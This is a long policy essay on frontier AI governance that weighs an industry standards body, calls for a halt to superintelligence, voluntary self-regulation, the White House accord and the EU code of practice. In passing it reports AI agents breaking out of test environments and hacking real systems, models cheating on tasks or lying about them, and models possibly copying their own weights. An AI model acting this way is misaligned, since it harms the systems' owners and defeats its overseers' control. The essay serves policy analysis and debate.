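The new body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. 李 reports that the planners had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this, though some of the planners doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. The planners did not expect the first round to include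 Meta or many open-source developers. It was also unclear what the body could do to a company that broke the rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

The companies still cite FINRA as their model, but they have left out a government supervisor like the SEC. Without one, their body would look more like an industry association with stricter rules. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies writing them.

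### Criticisms of the design

Many critics object first to industry funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their products and which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Hassabis proposes a mostly independent board to address this. FINRA's board already has more public than industry members, yet critics still worry that the public members' own conflicts of interest will gradually change its priorities.

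The three instead want companies to pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards, and institutions with a record of serving the public to evaluate the models. RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, might run the evaluations with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. This is a better safeguard than board seats alone, though someone else would have to fund the standards, most likely taxpayers or philanthropists.

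Testers also depend on the companies for access. A company usually decides what they may see, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. It would also cover internal models, which would help with dangers that arise before release.

Smaller developers have a different complaint. Axios reports fears that the rules will entrench the biggest companies, which already employ the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process. Hassabis's exemption stops protecting a startup when it builds a frontier model and starts competing with those companies.

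Foreign governments could also build models for their armed forces and never offer them in the United States. Kahn considers this a serious gap, since such a model could still cause a catastrophe. But the gap is a weak argument for an American pause, because a pause would not stop those governments either.

Even good tests achieve little if nobody has to act on the results. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise" unless companies must fix the faults it finds and everyone knows who is responsible for what. Hassabis's mandatory stage would partly meet these conditions, because a developer could not sell a model that failed.

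The tests may not be good enough to support such a decision. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon reach the top scores on benchmarks, evaluators often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model. The frequent revisions Hassabis proposes would deal with the first problem. For the others, Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes, monitoring its models continuously, and admitting that early results are provisional. They see these difficulties as reasons to design the body carefully, not to delay it. But a regulator with only provisional results would find it hard to keep a valuable product off the market, and could let a dangerous one through.

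## The case that audits cannot replace a halt

People who want a halt agree that nobody yet knows how to test advanced AI properly, but they don't think better-designed testing bodies will solve the problem. They argue that if no one can tell whether a system far more capable than people is safe, no one should build it, and an auditor's approval would only give false comfort.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in TIME on 29 March 2023. He had not signed the open letter because he thought it was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He called for governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI, track sales of AI chips, and be willing to bomb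 an unauthorised data centre.

Others have since made more detailed or more moderate demands. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to stop the training of systems above GPT-4's level. The Statement on Superintelligence launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The following month, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt.

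| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | All new large training runs, including those of governments and armies | No date or condition given |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | When people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
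| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | When researchers have solved the critical safety problems, possibly after decades |

MIRI's proposed treaty would limit training to less than a tenth of the compute that went into GPT-4. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models from the same compute. People could keep using existing models.

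The 2025 statement is much milder. Mowshowitz, who signed it, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement does not call for a pause today. On his reading, a company would have to stop only when its next step had a substantial chance of producing superintelligence.

The argument for a halt has four premises: nobody knows a standard that would make an advanced AI system safe, tests of one generation of models are weak evidence about the next, the first serious failure may be permanent, and audits make continued development look acceptable.

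### No known standard for superintelligence

An auditor needs a standard to check a system against. An automated process, rather than a programmer, shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting as many as trillions of numbers, and researchers cannot interpret those numbers well enough to tell what the model will try to do. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". They point out that companies have not solved even easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie about them.

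Some people at the leading companies agree. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. His statements are fairly strong evidence because an employee has little to gain from saying such things about the company's central problem.

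A standard can be useful without covering superintelligence. For example, a company can protect its models from theft without knowing how to align a system smarter than its staff. The lack of a standard for superintelligence is a good reason not to approve a superintelligent system today. It is a much weaker reason to stop training every model above GPT-4's level, unless companies could build a superintelligent system without knowing it.

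### From one generation to the next

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the important thresholds may not be obvious and that nobody can calculate in advance what will happen at each one. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can say with certainty how a model would act in situations that differ from its training. An auditor who tests a model too weak to escape human control, for instance, learns little about what it would do if it were strong enough to succeed.

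Hubinger agrees with Anthropic's risk report that its present models pose little risk, but worries about the superintelligence that could result when models improve their successors. If this worry is justified, auditors could correctly pass every model now on sale without knowing whether a later one would be safe.

Auditors can probably learn more about the next model by testing one that is slightly weaker than by testing one that is much weaker, which is an argument for slowing down as well as for stopping. Researchers can measure what auditors find in today's models, but they cannot run the same experiment on a superintelligence.

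### Failures that cannot be undone

Engineers usually learn from accidents, but Yudkowsky argues that with superhuman AI, people would have to succeed on "the first really critical try", because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

This makes small errors in auditing much more serious. Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance (an invented number) of being uncontrollable and passing its audit anyway. After ten generations, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If auditors learned enough to halve the risk with each generation, the total would be about 4%. A lot therefore depends on whether auditing improves faster than models become harder to judge.

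So far, people have recovered from the failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that they paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, thinks that OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face made an agreement to slow down more likely. Such accidents can serve as warnings, but a disaster may come without a warning. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, fears that people might not see the disaster coming, according to a post of hers that Shapira quotes in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.

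Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. With about 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and audits that halved the risk would still leave 400 million.

These numbers could justify giving up a great deal of progress, but they less clearly justify using force. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum post about the TIME article, argued that risking nuclear war makes sense for someone who is more than 99% sure of doom, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts the chance below 20%. Yudkowsky later explained that he meant governments should be willing to destroy a data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and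 that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. MIRI's treaty would also permit military action as a last resort.

### Audits as permission to continue

Some supporters of a halt think even well-done audits do harm. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing", or making the safety problem look manageable. Shapira argues that if a company known for caution builds advanced AI, it seems acceptable for anyone to build it. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Amodei's "race to the top", arguing that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and draws its competitors into both races.

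Companies seem to benefit from talking about safety. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI backed a federal requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that expected audits to stop its work would be less likely to support them.

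But the companies were already racing in 2023, when they faced hardly any outside audits, so audits did not start the race. Outside assessments can also make companies look bad. In its July 2026 safety index, the Future of Life Institute gave none of nine companies better than a C+ and called their efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate", according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so it is not a neutral judge.

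The charge that a reputation for safety can mask racing became much more prominent in November 2026. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the US non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement called "MisAnthropic". Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories, including Max Tegmark, who accused Anthropic's leaders of boasting to investors about the same technology they warned the public about.

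Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's filing for investors describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps build the next. In February the company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

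Anthropic did not immediately respond to the statement, but Amodei had answered similar charges from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in October by pointing to Anthropic's support for a California safety law, its strict filters against biological weapons, its delay of a powerful model and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these choices cost the company a lot. They are evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but Shapira had already accepted that its employees do, and the complaint is that a sincere company can still speed up a dangerous race.

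The statement is weaker evidence for a halt. It contains no call for one, and its signatories include people who want AI to advance faster. They agreed about Anthropic's conduct but probably would have disagreed about what should replace it.

### Three replies

One reply, which Amodei made about the 2023 pause, is that researchers need capable models to learn how to make AI safe. Under a halt, they could still study existing models, and the technical body that would run MIRI's treaty could approve some training runs for safety research. But researchers could not study newer models, which might show problems that today's do not.

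Supporters of a halt argue that tests on weaker systems reveal little about stronger ones, but if so, years of research on today's models might not show how to make superintelligence safe either. Yudkowsky thinks survival would require new scientific insights, and probably AI that does not consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". A halt would give people time to look for both, but they might not find them.

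Another reply is that a halt would need inspectors too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how inspections would work for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The developer would report its code, data and expected compute to the technical body. American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve the run. The body could examine the model during training and stop the run if it found something alarming. It would also test new models to revise the limits. These inspectors would have more power than the outside evaluators that companies now admit.

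Inspectors enforcing a halt would still have an easier basic task than auditors, because measuring whether a training run exceeds a limit is simpler than judging whether a finished system is safe. The treaty's ban on dangerous research would be harder to enforce. Scher (2025) admits in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, so inspectors would need a written standard for telling them apart as well.

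The third reply, which Amodei also makes, is that a country or company that stops alone gives up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept this, estimating that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months after an American pause began. In *Theory of Change*, PauseAI says it does not expect any single company or country to pause and therefore wants a treaty, though its 2024 proposal urged individual countries to begin at once.

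People who agree that a global pause would be best disagree about whether safety-minded people should keep building AI without one. The writer Scott Alexander supports a pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If safety-minded companies and employees drop out anyway, he argues, less careful people will build superintelligence. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz replies that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that quitting in public raises the alarm. Coxon's resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but getting a treaty would take much more than publicity.

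### Who could end a halt

A halt that can end needs a standard for ending it. The 2025 statement sets two conditions but gives no method for deciding when they are met. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, calling it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". On that reading, the prohibition is itself a safety standard, and someone still has to work out what "adequate" means.

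The policy writer Dean Ball objected to this part of the statement. He said he would have kept quiet about a permanent ban, but could not see how research would proceed under a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe. The research needed for the proof might itself be illegal. He also feared that enforcing the ban worldwide would require an organisation with almost unlimited power. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz does not think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That standard is more realistic, but people would still have to argue about what level is acceptable.

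Scientists seem far from a consensus. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. The statement does not specify how far that share would have to fall, or which scientists would count. Public support is easier to measure, but people could be wrong about whether a system is safe.

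At least two proposed treaties address who should decide whether AI development continues. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty under which development would continue until AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced AI, judged the risk unacceptable. MIRI's treaty would begin with a halt, and any fundamental change would need the unanimous consent of a council initially made up of the United States and China. Either country could then keep the halt in place, even if the other's scientists were convinced that it was safe to resume development.

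## The case for leaving standards to the companies

Some people think governments should not write any safety rules for AI yet, because the science is too young and the companies understand it far better than any official. President Trump has said he will "never stifle" the technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants each company to set its own pace instead of coordinating one across the industry, according to the Vietnamese outlet 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*. Vice President JD Vance, speaking on a podcast in September 2026, put the responsibility on the companies. Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) quotes his advice to developers who fear their own creations: "if you're building Frankenstein, stop." He added that they should also give other companies the tools to defend themselves, and should not ask the government for regulation.

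### Knowledge, speed and cost

A developer can watch a model throughout its training and change a test within hours, whereas an official would mostly have to ask the developer what to look for. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which it calls far from disinterested. If the companies would end up shaping the law anyway, a voluntary standard could get similar rules into use years earlier.

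Companies sometimes hold back a model without a law requiring it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But OpenAI alone decided which concerns were serious enough, and outsiders cannot know how many other concerns it overruled.

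Laws are also slow to change. If Congress had passed detailed testing rules in 2023, they would probably have dealt with what chatbots tell their users, but the worst accidents of 2026 involved agents that broke into other companies' computers. The voluntary accord that companies signed that September, about two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, specifically covers hacking by AI models. A regulator with the power to update its own rules might have moved as fast, so this is a better argument against putting tests into a statute than against having a regulator.

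Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb easily but a startup cannot. If an audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would take 5% of the annual revenue of a $100 million company, but 0.005% of the revenue of a $100 billion one. Other industries have had this problem. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose work Conversable Economist (2022) summarises, points out that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can. The costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank law, which Congress passed to make American banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business.

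Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as Demis Hassabis has proposed. That would not help those who release open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Townhall argues that open-source development depends on having no central gatekeeper, so a rule that creates one could end it. This is a real drawback, and it would hurt the main competition to OpenAI and Anthropic. But nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, which is the best reason to check a very dangerous one before its release.

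### Regulatory capture

The idea of regulatory capture, which critics have used against Anthropic, goes back to "The Theory of Economic Regulation", a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Many people had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public when markets fail. Stigler argued that "as a rule" an industry obtains its own regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Almost everyone now associates the article with the phrase "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in it.

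Companies can win favourable rules without bribing anyone. Suppose a rule keeps new competitors out of a market, which costs 300 million customers $1 each a year and earns five companies $60 million each. No customer will spend a day fighting over a dollar, and most will never hear of the rule, but each company will happily pay for lobbyists. Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Producers can also finance campaigns and offer politicians jobs later, as ProMarket (2021) explains. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

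Stigler put the claim too strongly. A second article in ProMarket lists this overstatement first among the paper's weaknesses, citing the words "as a rule". Stigler himself accepted that some regulations plainly burden the industry they cover. Peltzman defends a less absolute version of the claim, that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still protect large firms from small ones. An AI safety law could easily have both effects.

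*Law Proofing the Future* lists several features of AI that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, a large gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, universities, hospitals and media companies might also capture a central AI regulator. These groups could all lose income to AI, and could press the regulator to hold it back for reasons unrelated to safety.

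In September 2026, Trump's allies used this argument against Dario Amodei's plan to slow down. David Sacks told Anthropic to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel", and said that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, the plan would prove to be a bid for regulatory capture. In a clip that the journalist Rupar (2026) posted, Vance said it was strange that so many leading AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and compared it to a Trojan horse. Townhall noted that Amodei's essay left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. That criticism was fair at the time, but Amodei's November proposal would leave companies open to lawsuits even if they had followed the rules.

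The same suspicion applies to the people who oppose regulation. Townhall names Meta, whose open models compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, as the company with the most to lose from a federal approval process. Zuckerberg therefore had a commercial reason to oppose a regulator, just as Amodei may have had one to support it. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the conservative columnist Carney (2026) writes that big business does not need to capture rules it created. If so, replacing a law companies helped write with a standard they wrote alone does not solve the problem.

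In Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, companies benefit from capturing a regulator because the state can force their competitors to obey a rule or leave the market. A voluntary standard has the advantage of giving nobody that power, but this also means nobody can enforce the standard against a company that signs and then ignores it.

### The White House accord

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president five days earlier, as first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg sent a draft to the other executives before they met Trump for lunch, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it,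 according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). 24h reports that in a phone call with Trump in August, Zuckerberg had opposed an independent regulator modelled on FINRA.

The accord is about 300 words long and commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits". *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes most of them. The accord originally had no timetable, but on 3 December the companies and a White House task force agreed on the dates in the right-hand column, which come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

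| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking into other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
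| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

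The signatories were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the lunch but did not sign. Neither did the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. AMD and Palantir are not leading developers of frontier models, but Microsoft and Amazon train large models of their own, and both made safety promises to the White House in 2023.

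A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other because "their companies are at stake", as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The companies do have some reason to police each other, since a serious accident at one could bring regulation on all of them. But a company usually can't see what happens inside a competitor's training runs, and may not want to draw attention to faults it shares.

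The layers resemble the way companies check their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and a board committee. But financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company didn't write. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor. Each company writes its own controls, and the auditor checks whether they work "as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as it intended. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually close this gap.

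The December dates make it easier to tell whether the companies are keeping their word, at least about hiring people and holding meetings. But the wording is still loose; according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they may have little to audit at first, because the companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due.

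Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to. So how much the accord adds depends heavily on how well companies have kept such promises before.

### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have experts test their models before release, to protect unreleased models from theft and to help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

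In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric that awarded points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of them scored zero.

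A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well and kept quiet about it. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether a company kept its promise, so these commitments gave companies little reason to fear being caught breaking them.

The next promises were more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four others joined later. Each framework was to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

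In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies gave a numerical limit for tolerable risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

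The criteria were stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a score of 35% does not mean a company broke two-thirds of its promises. The study also graded documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Still, a framework without a clear stopping point omits the Seoul commitment that would be hardest for a company to keep.

When people disagree about whether a company has broken a voluntary promise, nobody has the authority to decide. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and the dispute had no formal consequences.

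*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of how companies put AI ethics into practice, concludes that any policy that relies on voluntary compliance will run into the same limits. In data privacy and civil rights, the threat of fines and lawsuits turned practices companies had considered "nice to have" into "must haves".

### When companies rewrite their own rules

Companies can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. Anthropic published the first major safety framework in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for such models to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic presented this as a minor change. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the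 non-profit Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders would review.

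OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, already allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision publicly.

Supporters of voluntary standards can reasonably answer that companies are supposed to revise them, since the standards were kept out of law to make them flexible. Anthropic's point about unclear tests, for example, is something a company learns only by trying to follow its own rules. But outsiders often can't tell whether a company changed a rule because it was useless or because it had become a burden. Kaplan's argument about competitors would apply to almost any burdensome safeguard, however useful. It also suggests that companies need a rule that binds their rivals too, which is the main argument for legislation.

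Companies still sometimes hold back at their own expense, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run in November 2026. By then it no longer had a rule requiring the delay, and its leaders could have chosen to go ahead.

### Whether weak rules are worse than none

Other critics think the accord is too weak. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The computer scientist Robin Jia thought it unwise to put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents.

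Weak rules can do harm by reassuring people too early. Zuckerberg said the accord "should give people more confidence" that AI will work as intended. If the public and Congress believe this before the auditors have learned anything, they have less reason to ask for stronger rules. There is little sign so far that this has happened. Bills that would require audits are still before lawmakers, and the White House dropped its plan for a standards body before anyone drafted the accord, so the accord did not displace that plan.

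Industry rules can also shape later laws. *Minimum Viable Ethics* warns of "legal endogeneity", in which companies gradually determine what it means to comply with the laws that cover them. They set up committees and procedures, which regulators and courts come to accept as compliance whether or not they protect anyone. The study cites privacy law as a precedent. The accord could easily take this course, because its text already suggests that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could then give legal force to an audit in which each company sets its own test.

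Voluntary rules can give lawmakers something to build on. The safety frameworks from Seoul were weak, but California and the European Union later built legal duties around similar documents. By the end of January 2027, the six signatories of the accord should have auditors, internal teams and written minimum standards that a future regulator could use. But those standards may differ widely, and lawmakers who based a law on them would have to choose among them or settle for the lowest.

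## What the shared rules would have to contain

Lawmakers who want a single standard for advanced AI could start from the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is the most detailed model available. Independent experts spent nine months drafting it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

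The companies' own safety frameworks cover many of the same topics. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies test for severe risks, then try to reduce them with information security, safeguards on release and procedures for accountability. But some developers have no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight developers and lists a framework for each of the five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

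### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations pose "systemic risk". The experts who wrote the EU code assumed that this threshold would affect only 5 to 15 companies. On the day the code was published, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or add measures of capability.

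A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which makes it a practical trigger for early checks. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but nobody can test it until the model exists. OpenAI proposes perplexity scores as a measure. These come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). 李 reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not settled on a definition of "frontier model" for their planned standards body. A shared standard would probably need a compute threshold before training and capability tests afterwards.

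The EU code also lets a company skip much of the assessment for a model that is no more capable than a "safe reference model". Any model released before the code came out can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The baseline for safety can therefore be a model that never went through the full assessment.

### Risk thresholds

Under the EU code, a company must define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the main risks. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the company must estimate when its models will reach it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies therefore have to decide, before they have a product ready to sell, which capabilities would be unacceptable.

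Each company defines its own capability tiers, so two companies could both follow their own rules and still have very different limits. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's two levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't give a number for what counts as sufficient.

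OpenAI defines severity more precisely. It counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This definition sets no maximum acceptable probability for such an incident.

Risk also depends on more than a model's capabilities. A model that can plan a cyberattack poses much less risk in a sealed test environment than on the open internet. AI Frontiers notes that companies typically compare test results with a capability threshold without estimating the actual risk. The EU code requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, though it accepts ratings as loose as "moderate".

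### Tests and safeguards

The code has far more detail on how to test than on what counts as passing. Testers must try to bring out everything a model can do, using at least the skills of a likely attacker. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. They must also do some open-ended testing, since a fixed list of questions will miss unexpected behavior. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

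Neither the code nor the company frameworks set common tests with pass marks. Leaving such tests out keeps the rules from going out of date, but one company's results may then not be comparable with another's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, acknowledges this problem in a report on outside assessments.

Companies can also choose their safeguards. They might filter dangerous material out of the training data, block certain requests, or give a new model only to vetted users at first. The safeguards must hold up against people trying to break them, and companies must test whether they do.

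### Protecting the weights

The code is most concrete about security. A company must keep a register of every copy of an unreleased model's weights, encrypt them and limit who can access them. It must plan for an attack by about ten professional hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million. It must also plan for threats from insiders, including AI models, because a model could copy its own weights to an outside computer.

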